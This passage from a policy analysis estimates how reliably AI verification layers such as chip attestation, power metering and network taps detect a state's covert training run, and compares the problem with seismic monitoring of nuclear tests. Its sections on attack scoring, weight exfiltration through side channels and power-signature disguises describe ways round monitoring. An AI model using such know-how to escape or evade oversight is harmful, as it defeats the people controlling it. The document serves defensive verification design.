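| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months, and 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
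| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Knowledge is restricted if a developer shares it with other firms under a confidentiality agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. Opportunity is moderate if the attacker needs the product for less than a month and uses fewer than 100 samples, and difficult if the attack takes at least a month of access or at least 100 samples. Access is unlimited if samples are easy to get and using them carries no risk of detection.

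The total determines which levels of vulnerability analysis, labelled AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can still claim after evaluators find a working attack:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

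### Scoring an invented attack

Suppose an attacker wants to extract the signing key from an attestation chip. The work takes two months (7 points) and needs an expert (6), restricted documents (3), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 24, so the attack potential is High. The chip fails AVA_VAN.5 but still meets AVA_VAN.4.

That score suits a thief who has to get hold of the chips, but in the example case the inspected state owns them. If nobody is watching the servers, opportunity scores 0 and the total falls to 20. That is still rated High, but one point less would make it Moderate.

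Other plausible changes move the total much further:

| Assumption | Total | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 24 | High |
| The attacker owns the chips and nobody is watching | 20 | High |
| As above, but standard equipment is enough | 16 | Moderate |
| As above, with specialised equipment, but AI tools cut the work to two weeks | 15 | Moderate |
| Someone has published the method, so a proficient person can repeat it in a week with standard equipment and public information | 4 | Basic |
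| The verifier guards the servers, and the attacker must reach all 1,250 of them | 30 | Beyond High |

The fifth row is the closest to the published physical attacks on the processors that Nvidia's H100 relies on, because academic researchers have already done the difficult work. The last row shows that a verifier can make the attack harder without strengthening the chip, by using guards and cameras to take away the unlimited access that made the attack easy. The methodology also allows for an opportunity of "none", where the attack needs more time than the attacker can get. One of its examples is an attack that takes two weeks at a site with regular patrols, where nobody could work undetected for that long.

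AI could make old scores too high. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists AI agents as a new topic for evaluators who estimate how long it takes to find and exploit a software flaw. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. Scores should therefore be dated, as detection estimates should.

Even a simple score involves judgement. In an example from the methodology, a layman with easy access to a terminal guesses a four-digit code in about 42 hours. The methodology's table appears to give one point for the time and one for the access, but the example's total is one. A one-point difference rarely matters, but it would for the attack that scored 20.

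### What the grade leaves out

States can mount much stronger attacks than the bands cover. A team of experts in several fields (8 points), working for four months (13) with specialised equipment (4) on chips it owns, scores 25 without any secret information. Many governments could afford that, and it is already beyond the strictest level. The time score also stops rising after six months, so a two-year programme gets the same time score as a seven-month one.

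A certificate gives little information about attacks far above the certified level. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, tells evaluators in its *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* to report only the remaining weaknesses in the next band up. A product certified at AVA_VAN.2 may have weaknesses that a Moderate attacker could exploit, and the evaluators need not mention them.

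The points also measure what an attack needs, regardless of how easily a particular attacker can get it. Critical knowledge scores 11 points, nearly half of the total needed for the top band, but a government that can order a domestic chipmaker to hand over its designs can get that knowledge with almost no effort.

Staying hidden matters most to a cheater, but it affects the score only through the opportunity factor. The other four factors don't account for the need to keep technicians quiet, or to send forged reports for 90 days without a mismatch that the verifier would notice. The score therefore understates the effort a covert cheater needs, whereas ignoring a state's budget makes the product look safer than it is.

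Evaluators may also dismiss an attack because of where the product will operate. According to the board's corrections, for instance, tampering may be unexploitable if only authorised users have physical access. That is reasonable for a company protecting itself against outsiders. In the example case, however, the authorised users are the inspected state's own staff, so evaluators would be dismissing the attack because of a restriction that does nothing to protect the verifier.

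The vendor normally commissions and pays for the evaluation, so laboratories have a commercial reason to be lenient. In the Netherlands, for example, the laboratories are commercial firms licensed by TrustCB, which runs the national scheme with the interior ministry. The vendor also writes the description of the attacker that the product should resist and chooses the level to aim for. Certifiers supervise the laboratories and can catch careless testing, but they cannot widen a scope that the vendor has drawn too narrowly. The parties to an AI agreement could fix both problems by writing the attacker description themselves and choosing the laboratory jointly.

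The same band name can also cover different scores in different systems. O'Donoghue compares the general methodology with a version for smart cards, in which 24 points is only Enhanced-Basic and High starts at 31. The smart-card version scores finding a weakness and exploiting it separately, so the same attack can receive a different total. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has a third set of rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers devices closer to a verifier's sealed sensor or network tap.

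Attacks that combine several flaws are especially hard to score. O'Donoghue describes a real attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor that chained four flaws. Finding each one scored only 6 to 8 points. Adding the four scores gives 24 to 32, while scoring the chain by its hardest flaw gives 8. He says the smart-card rules hardly consider such attacks. The general methodology also warns that one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so a product can be weaker than its separate scores suggest.

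These totals are not probabilities. The board describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and accepts that evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies. It also says that, except at the extremes, the chance of an attack is hard to derive from the attacker's motivation. An estimator can use attack potential to rank evasion routes and to check that a red team had enough resources, but cannot conclude from it that a chip scoring 24 is twice as likely to expose a cheater as one scoring 12.

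### Chips and modules with certificates

The H100 has a certificate, but under a different standard. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the chip passed FIPS 140-3, an American and Canadian standard for products that use cryptography, at Level 2. Corsec is the consultancy that helped Nvidia get the certificate, so its claim that the result brings "a high degree" of security is partly advertising. The announcement is undated, but *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from the testing firm atsec, dates the certificate numbered immediately before the H100's to 28 July 2026, so the H100's is probably from about the same time.

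By then, the published attacks on the processors beside the H100 had already undermined the H100's reports. The certificate can still be accurate, because it covers only the H100's cryptography, but a verifier has to rely on the whole server. The certificate should therefore hardly change the starting estimate for attestation in the example case.

Nvidia also holds a Common Criteria certificate for software that separates programs on its DRIVE platform for vehicles. SGS Brightsight was the evaluation laboratory, and the certification report (Brown, 2026) is dated 19 February. The entry *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* on sec-certs, a site that tracks certificates, lists the assurance level as EAL4 with one addition, for handling flaws. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, which covers attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, or 13 points, so the certificate does not cover the invented attack,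 which scores 20 or 24.

Other modules are waiting for FIPS certificates. The review of Nvidia's Vera PSC module began on 16 September 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The security engine in Amazon's Nitro cards reached the final stage in June 2026, more than a year after joining the queue, according to its sec-certs entry. New attacks can appear during such a wait, so an estimator should check when a module was tested as well as when it was certified.

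### The cost of moving a model out

Physical limits can determine how much effort evasion takes, regardless of the cheater's skill. Suppose the state has trained a forbidden model inside a monitored part of a data centre and wants to use it elsewhere. Network taps monitor the declared cables, so the state has to send the model through a hidden channel, such as radio signals or vibrations in a pipe.

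MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) calculates how long this would take if the verifier could keep hidden channels down to 5 kilobits a second. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in eight bits, has 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits:

5.6 × 10¹¹ bits / 5,000 bits per second = 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.5 years

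In 90 days, the state could move about 7% of the model. The verifier therefore only needs to limit leaks, which would be far less expensive than blocking every one.

Without defences, the hidden channels could be much faster. MIRI collects rates that other researchers have demonstrated in laboratories, and they imply the following times for the same model:

| Hidden channel | Demonstrated rate | Time to move the model |
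|---|---|---|
| Power line, using software alone | 1 kilobit a second | 18 years |
| Radio emissions from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits a second | 65 days |
| Ultrasound in air over 6 metres, with purpose-built devices | 180 kilobits a second | 36 days |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel, with purpose-built devices | 17 megabits a second | 9 hours |

The verifier can lower these rates by weakening the signal or adding noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate C, in bits per second, for a channel with bandwidth B in hertz, signal power S and noise power N:

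C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Limiting a channel 1 GHz wide to 1 kilobit a second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI proposes sheet-metal enclosures, filters on the power cables, jammers, and sensors that listen for hidden transmissions. It cites tests in which existing enclosures weakened radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. Enclosures for AI racks would probably weaken signals less because they need openings for air, power and optical cables, which is one reason to add jammers.

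Engineers can test each of these parts separately and put the measured values into the formula. They need to find out only what signals could get through, not what a cheating government would do. But the result covers only the channels they have tested. MIRI claims that its list of possible channels is complete, calls this a strong claim, and invites people to find gaps. The design comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI says governments will probably want to build a prototype and have a red team attack it.

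The power cables alone could use up the allowance of 5 kilobits a second. Commercial filters let low frequencies through, and MIRI calculates that the 64 cables serving one enclosure could together carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second. Even the slower rate would move the model in ten days. MIRI expects added noise to reduce each cable to tens of bits a second, but at 78 bits a second each, the 64 cables would still use the entire allowance.

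The transfer time also depends on the number of enclosures. MIRI's example enclosure holds eight racks with 72 chips each, so 10,000 chips would fill about 18 enclosures. If each enclosure can leak 5 kilobits a second and sends a different part of the model, the transfer takes 72 days instead of three and a half years, though the state would still have to get the data past any defences at the edge of the building. A verifier should therefore set the limit for the whole site.

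The size of the model makes a similar difference. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, would take 65 days. The three-year figure applies only if the violation requires sending out the large model. A state that ran the model on the same site and sent out only short answers would need very little bandwidth.

These defences look cheap compared with the hardware they protect. MIRI estimates that parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per enclosure, roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks inside. That meets Cankaya's target for any retrofit of below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy about $40 million of equipment each time.

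### Lost computing and delay

Evading a layer can also be expensive because it wastes computing. The best power-meter disguise required 93% extra computing, which would come to 20 million chip-hours in the example case. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the disguise would cost about $40 million, whereas the parts for attacking attestation on every server would cost about $1.25 million. A power meter may therefore be more expensive to evade than attestation hardware with a known break, even if a disguise can often fool the meter.

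If a state already owns the chips, the main burden of evasion is delay, which gives other layers more time to detect the run. With the same chips, the disguised run takes 174 days instead of 90. If the other layers together have a 0.5% chance of detecting the run each day, their chance of detecting it rises from 36% over 90 days to 58% over 174.

The comparison rests on small-scale experiments, and a state might find a disguise that wastes less computing.

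### Bug bounties and exploit prices

Markets are a possible but uncertain source of the missing prices. Companies pay bounties to researchers who report flaws, and brokers buy exploits (working attacks) to sell to governments and other customers.

The price paid in a completed sale of an attack is the most a state would need to pay for that one step, as long as the flaw remains unrepaired and a seller is willing to deal with the state. A government may have its own specialists who can find the flaw for less.

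An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of the minimum cost of evading a layer. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of success has no financial reason to spend more than a tenth of the reward. An unclaimed bounty of $1 million might therefore show only that a few $100,000 attempts failed, and it is no evidence at all if nobody tried. The organiser should record how many teams took part and how long they worked, because those figures are more informative than the size of the reward.

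Exploit prices depend on demand as well as difficulty. An exploit for a popular phone can be expensive because many agencies want it, while few buyers have a use for a forged report from an AI chip. O'Donoghue says that most interest is in attacks over a network, because modern devices are connected. A price list is likely to be least informative about physical attacks, which are the attacks most available to a state that hosts the chips.

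A verifier could get a more useful price by offering a reward for a working attack. It could give several teams the same chips and access that the inspected state would have, offer $250,000, and double the reward every six months until a team succeeds. After two years, the reward would be $4 million. A team might hold back a finished attack to wait for more money, but it would risk a rival claiming the reward first. From the first successful claim and the teams' records of their work, the verifier could roughly estimate what the attack costs people outside government.

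### Converting cost into a detection probability

Officials who need a detection probability have to combine the cost with a guess about what the state can spend. Suppose that an attack on attestation costs K. If the state can afford it, the detection probability is d₀, and if it has to use some inferior method, the probability is d₁. For a state that will cheat either way, the estimate is:

d = P(budget < K) × d₁ + P(budget ≥ K) × d₀

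The budget is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten in either direction. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the budget follows a bell curve, can represent this. If M is the median and 90% of the distribution lies between M/10 and 10M, then:

P(budget < K) = Φ(log₁₀(K/M) / 0.61)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

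The cost K has two parts, a one-off cost F of finding the method and a cost v for each of n machines, so K = F + nv. O'Donoghue explains why the split matters. When each device has its own key, losing one key exposes only one device, but an attack that scales easily to other devices is "catastrophic". Suppose that a new method costs $5 million to find. The table keeps the values used earlier for attestation, a d₁ of 90% and a d₀ of 20%:

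| What the attack requires | Total cost | Detection probability if the median budget is $10 million | If it is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method, and a $1,000 device for each of 1,250 servers | $1.25 million | 25% | 20% |
| A new method, after which one stolen key serves the whole site | $5 million | 42% | 21% |
| A new method, and a $1,000 device for each server | $6.25 million | 46% | 22% |
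| A new method, and $50,000 of work on each server | $67.5 million | 84% | 47% |

Raising the cost per server increases the estimate far more than protecting the design from discovery does, because the state pays that cost 1,250 times. The state's budget matters just as much. In the last row, raising the median budget from $10 million to $100 million cuts the estimate from 84% to 47%. With a median of $1 billion, roughly what Iraq spent on enriching uranium, the estimate falls to 22%, barely above the value for a broken layer.

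The main objection to measuring cost instead of detection is that, even if the engineering estimate is excellent, the answer depends on a number that intelligence agencies have to guess. For a poor state or a smuggler, the money may be a real obstacle. A major power can probably afford an attack that costs less than the chips themselves, so only the risk of exposure holds it back. The deterrence condition, which weighs the gain from cheating against the chance and consequences of getting caught, then matters more than the budget.

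Counting risky actions is often a better conversion for a rich state. Technicians who tamper with a server have to open it, and each time a guard or camera might notice. If the chance of that is q for each server and the chances are independent, the probability that someone notices at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is only 0.1%, opening all 1,250 servers carries a 71% chance of exposure, while opening a single server to steal a key that works on all of them carries a 0.1% chance. Engineers can estimate q without knowing the state's finances, by sending technicians to open servers in a guarded test hall. The formula fails if the state knows of a blind spot that covers every rack, because 1,250 openings would then be no riskier than one.

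## How estimates of seismic test monitoring compared with real tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that seismographs can record thousands of kilometres away. In 1958 scientists estimated how small an explosion a worldwide network of seismographs could identify, although no such network existed and they had data from only one underground test. Later tests showed where they had gone wrong. This is probably the best-documented case of governments estimating a verification capability before they needed it.

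### The Geneva network

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes underground explosions as the hardest problem because earthquakes produce similar waves. A network might detect an event but be unable to identify it.

Telling an earthquake from an explosion depended on which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves towards the source. One clear first movement towards the source therefore rules out an explosion. The experts agreed that at least five stations had to receive a signal strong enough to show the direction.

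This requirement largely determined the size of the network. The Western delegation calculated that identifying explosions of one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100. The two delegations then settled on a target of five kilotons, for which the Western figure was 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet figure 130. In the final report, they adopted the Western number, added about ten ships, and claimed that the network would identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons.

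Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the experts extrapolated their underground estimate from a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957 called Rainier. They had far more data on explosions in the air, so they could check those estimates against many observations, but nobody could do this for the underground estimate. When the Soviet delegation calculated from theory how far the sound of an explosion would carry, three Western scientists compared the result with more than 200 observations and found that the real ranges were much shorter.

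### The revision after Hardtack II

Data to check these estimates came within months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, in which five underground explosions produced significant seismic waves. American officials were discussing the results by the end of December, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier test had led scientists to expect. Beyond 2,000 kilometres, the first movement was also weaker than expected relative to the rest of the signal. A group of seismologists concluded that the Geneva statements about five-kiloton explosions "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

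The weaker signal explains only part of the fourfold change. If signal strength is proportional to yield, as American seismologists thought, a signal at 60% of the expected strength raises a five-kiloton threshold to 5/0.6, or about eight kilotons. The rest presumably came from the weak first movement. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told the officials that the ability to detect explosions had hardly changed and that the significant change was in the ability to identify them. He also warned that more tests could raise or lower the figures.

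American estimates of the existing national system already separated detection from identification. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* estimated that the system had a 90–100% chance of detecting an underground explosion of ten kilotons or more, but could not identify it as nuclear. When each step has its own estimate, analysts can use a new measurement to correct the relevant estimate without changing the others.

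The revision also suggested ways to improve the monitoring network. The president's science advisers calculated that increasing the seismographs at each station from 10 to 100 might improve the signal-to-noise ratio about threefold. Random noise averages out in proportion to the square root of the number of instruments, and the square root of ten is about 3.2. The advisers also considered adding small unmanned stations 100 to 150 kilometres apart.

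Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When the scientists met again in late 1959, they fitted different formulas to the same five explosions. Here Y is the yield in kilotons and M is the magnitude, a scale on which each unit means a tenfold stronger signal:

American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the first formula and 4.2 by the second. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this small gap greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American scientists estimated 25,000 a year, while the Soviet scientists eventually said 3,000. The Geneva experts had assumed 10,000.

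Much of the disagreement was about which readings to keep. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered readings unreliable, and two Californian stations with low values. For the 22-kiloton Blanca test, this raised the average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. The American scientists kept every reading. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, but found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. If both sides had agreed before the tests on which readings to exclude, they would have had less room to choose the rule that suited them.

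### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

Meanwhile, scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had proposed defeating the network by setting off explosions in large underground cavities. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush them, so much less energy goes into seismic waves. RAND calculated that this could weaken the signal by as much as 300 times, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one. The Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

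The figure of 300 combined the effects of the cavity and the type of rock. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* explains that the figure came from comparing an explosion in a salt cavity with Rainier, which had taken place in tuff. A fair test needed paired explosions in the same material, so researchers set off chemical charges in a Louisiana salt mine, some in spherical cavities and others packed into the salt. According to *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* (Allen and Adams, 1961), the charges ranged from 20 pounds to a ton, and the theory predicted a 130-fold reduction for these pairs.

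Vela Uniform, an American research programme on detecting underground explosions, later tested the theory with nuclear devices. On 22 October 1964, a device of about five kilotons called Salmon exploded 830 metres down in a Mississippi salt dome and left a cavity. On 3 December 1966, a second device, Sterling, exploded inside that cavity with a yield of 350 tons, according to the Nuclear Museum. Seismologists found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of about 72, so Sterling looked like a packed explosion of roughly five tons.

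The Soviet scientists were therefore wrong to dismiss muffling. But the measured reduction was little more than half the factor of 130 predicted for salt, and about a quarter of the factor of 300 that had alarmed negotiators. Sterling's cavity may have muffled less than an undamaged one, because the Salmon explosion had already cracked and weakened the surrounding salt.

One measurement of a small explosion also can't show how large an explosion a state could hide with this method. The cavity's volume has to grow roughly in proportion to the yield, so a 35-kiloton explosion would need about 100 times the volume that a 350-ton one does. The state would have to dig that cavity and dispose of the waste unnoticed. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* adds a pair of Soviet explosions from 1971 and 1976, but they were also in a salt dome, so neither pair shows how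 well a cavity works in hard rock.

Vela Uniform also paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs whose records were available to researchers. Barth reports that the Defense Department raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

### The bias in Soviet yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Verifying the limit required estimating the size of a test as well as detecting it. American formulas for estimating yield from seismic signals came mostly from tests in Nevada, where the hot rock far below the surface absorbs a lot of seismic energy. The older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there produced a stronger signal at distant stations, and a Nevada formula would overestimate its yield.

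Suppose the same explosion registers 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. The American formula would give a yield that is too high by a factor of 10^0.35, or about 2.2, so a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 340 kilotons. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration described several Soviet tests as likely violations of the limit.

The same mistake makes a verifier too pessimistic about detection. If explosions in Kazakhstan produce stronger signals than explosions of the same yield in Nevada, a network can detect smaller explosions there than the Nevada data suggest. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) equates one kiloton with a magnitude of about 4, which is between the values given by the two 1959 formulas and closer to the Soviet one. This comparison is rough because magnitude scales differ.

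More readings of the same kind would not have removed the bias. Suppose that yield estimates for an unfamiliar site have two errors: an offset of about 0.3 magnitude units that affects every explosion there, and a random error of about 0.1 units that varies between explosions. The combined error is:

√(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32 units, or a factor of 2.1 in yield

Measuring the true yield of one explosion at the site reduces the error in the next yield estimate to a factor of about 1.4. Measuring four reduces it to 1.3. Recording a thousand explosions of unknown yield would not change the offset.

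The two governments eventually made such measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they worked together to measure the yields of tests by each side. The 150-kiloton treaty entered into force in 1990. The National Academies consider the calibration of the Soviet sites in the 1980s a success. Yield estimates for uncalibrated sites are still uncertain by a factor of about two.

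### Later thresholds and the tests that followed

Governments never built the 1958 network, so nobody could directly test the claim about what it could detect. Its successor is the International Monitoring System, which the test-ban treaty's organisation (CTBTO) has been building since the 1990s. A 2012 assessment, cited by the National Academies, concluded that the system could detect any explosion above one kiloton anywhere in the world if the explosive was packed tightly into rock. That threshold is far below the earlier 20 kilotons, but part of the drop came from better instruments and analysis, so the difference doesn't measure the error in the early estimates.

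On 13 May 1998, two days after a group of larger tests, India announced that it had exploded two devices of less than a kiloton each. Foreign seismologists found no signal from them. The devices may have been weaker than India said, or the ground may have absorbed more energy than expected. The monitoring system was also unfinished. Without an independent measurement of the yields, an estimator can't count these tests as two missed detections at the announced size.

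North Korea's six tests from 2006 to 2017 give a clearer result. The National Academies describe detection and identification as robust for all of them, including one that was probably below a kiloton. This agrees with the predicted threshold. But six detections in six tests put the lower 95% confidence bound on the detection probability at only 61%, even if we treat the tests as independent, which they were not because they took place at one site. North Korea also announced its tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state was trying to hide.

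Each test also made the next easier to recognise. Seismologists have detected events between magnitude 1.7 and 3.4 on and around the North Korean site by searching for waveforms that match earlier recordings. If a state tested at a new site, they would have no recordings of an earlier explosion there to match.

### The disputed signal of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. CTBTO head Robert Floyd replied that the organization's stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA.

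On 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded a single explosion of magnitude 2.75, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He said that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining, and that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a cavity. China called the allegation "entirely unfounded".

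In a statement the same day, the CTBTO (2026) said its system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". It said both were far below the system's threshold for identifying nuclear explosions, about 500 tonnes, and that their cause could not be determined from these data alone. This is compatible with its earlier statement, because a system can detect an event that it cannot identify. The two positions it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion unless they are badly wrong, as they may be for such weak signals.

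Other evidence was inconclusive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that the images neither supported nor disproved the claim. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that an outside expert told NPR there was no strong conclusive evidence either way. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: a test below the system's threshold, an event that its data centre missed, or no test at all. Kitov searched for overlooked events by comparing waveforms.

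The size of the supposed explosion depends almost entirely on whether there was a cavity. Sterling's reduction of 72 times is worth 1.86 magnitude units, so a muffled explosion that registered 2.75 would have registered 4.61 if packed into rock. The two formulas of 1959 then give:

| Assumption | American formula | Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 130 tonnes | 7 tonnes |
| A cavity as effective as Sterling's | 9 kilotons | 4 kilotons |

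These figures are only illustrative, because the Soviet value of 7 tonnes is far smaller than the yields of the explosions used to fit the formulas, and Sterling took place in salt. They still show why a detection estimate has to specify the concealment. Published thresholds, such as the one from 2012, are for explosions with no concealment.

The treaty provides for inspections to resolve such disputes, but only once it enters into force. The network picked up a sign, but the verifier had no way to follow it up and reach a finding. Baker, who wrote before the allegation, counted the International Monitoring System among the nuclear verification systems with no known major failures. If the American claim is true, the system has had one, but nobody outside the governments concerned can yet say whether it is.

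### Why the estimates could improve

Seismologists never had to wait for a violation to test their instruments, because hundreds of natural earthquakes occur every day. Each one shows whether stations are working, how strongly waves arrive and whether analysts can locate the source. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compares that magnitude-4.8 event with earlier earthquakes and past nuclear tests, and reports that it looked more like the earthquakes.

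Real explosions were also plentiful, since the United States and the Soviet Union conducted more than 1,700 nuclear tests during the Cold War, many at known places and times. Researchers have since used chemical explosions of known size to fill some of the gaps in the data. In one American series in Nevada, they vary the depth and the surrounding rock. They also plan to set off a charge where earthquakes occurred in 1993, so that its waves travel through the same ground as the earthquakes' waves did.

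The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is still studying muffling. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The agency plans to use the data to check its models. On the day of the experiment, NNSA (2026) described it as increasing the country's ability to detect small explosions. This was premature, because nobody could have analysed the data and measured an improvement by then.

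Scientists in rival countries could also check each other's work by recalculating a magnitude from the same readings. The physics of seismic waves is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, even though the rock differs. Governments receive the International Monitoring System's data continuously, researchers can request some of it, and other seismic networks publish theirs. Daley notes that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the 1996 treaty.

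### Known signals for AI verification layers

The closest AI equivalent of an earthquake is a declared job. If a verifier knows which program ran on which chips, it can compare the expected signal with the one its instruments recorded. Layers differ greatly in how much such jobs can teach:

| Layer | Known cases available for calibration | What those cases leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Declared training and inference on known chips | Disguised training, and unfamiliar power equipment |
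| Network taps | Traffic from declared jobs that the verifier can re-run | Traffic designed to resemble a permitted job |
| Location checks by timing | Replies from chips at known places | Replies signed elsewhere with a stolen key |
| Satellite searches | Data centres whose owners do not hide them | Hidden sites |
| Inspections | Genuine chips and deliberately altered ones | How a host's staff behave under orders to deceive |
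| Chip attestation | Valid reports from honest chips | Forged reports |

Power monitoring is the AI verification technology most like seismic monitoring. Every computation uses energy, and the signal varies in strength. Large training runs are also still legal, so researchers can record them before any ban makes them scarce. A verifier could avoid the Nevada mistake by calibrating each site separately. Running one known training job behind each meter would show whether the site has power equipment that filters out the signal. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such equipment made detection much less likely.

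Testing disguises requires an experiment like the one in Mississippi. The operators of a cooperating data centre could run the same training job twice, once openly and once with the best known disguise, and measure how much weaker the signal became. This would replace a simulated figure with a measured one, and might also show that the disguise requires more computing at full scale than the 93% found in small experiments.

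Analysts have little data for calibrating estimates of how well chip attestation detects cheating. Honest chips can produce thousands of valid reports a day, but these show only how often the verifier wrongly rejects a valid report. A report signed with a stolen key can be identical to a genuine one, so analysts have no weaker version of the signal to learn from. They can use a small earthquake to help predict how a slightly larger explosion will look, but a failed attack on a chip reveals little about the chance that a different attack will work. Estimates for attestation therefore have to rely more on past hardware compromises, red-team trials and the cost of evasion.

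### Where the comparison fails

The inspected state chooses its own declared jobs, so it could use them to mislead a verifier, as no state could do with earthquakes. It could run permitted work with a training-like rhythm for months, until the verifier raised the alarm threshold to avoid frequent false alarms, and then start a forbidden run. The Geneva experts met a similar problem when the Eastern delegations proposed using existing national seismic stations. According to Scoville, this was impractical because a state could easily falsify the records. An AI verifier would need to choose some calibration jobs itself, at times the state cannot predict.

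Seismographs can also be placed in another country, while power meters, network taps and cameras have to be inside the site or next to it. There, the host may be able to tamper with them or alter the signal before it reaches them.

The rock beneath Kazakhstan has hardly changed since 1988, so the calibration from that year is still useful. A power profile of the H100 may not apply to the next generation of chips, or to H100s running a new training method. Calibration jobs would therefore have to continue for as long as the agreement lasts, like the planted violations discussed earlier.

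The seismic estimates also took decades to improve. Daley argues that AI verification cannot wait that long and proposes short, revisable rounds of testing, which national or unofficial groups could begin before governments agree on a treaty.

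## Combining uncertain layers and testing the result

Seismologists eventually had enough data to replace their early guesses. For most AI verification layers, an estimator will have only a range of defensible values. Suppose that work on the example case has produced these ranges:

- chip attestation, 20% to 70%
- power monitoring, 30% to 80%
- inspection, 40% to 90%

Averaging over the ranges, with every value in each range treated as equally likely and the layers assumed to be independent, gives a combined detection probability of 91%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The apparent precision comes from those two assumptions. Carrying the ranges themselves through the calculation makes the first unnecessary, and the independence assumption can be dropped.

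### Independent and dependent layers

If the layers are independent, improving any of them raises the combined probability D. Its lowest value therefore comes from the three low ends, and its highest from the three high ends:

lowest D = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.664

highest D = 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.994

The combined range is 66% to 99%.

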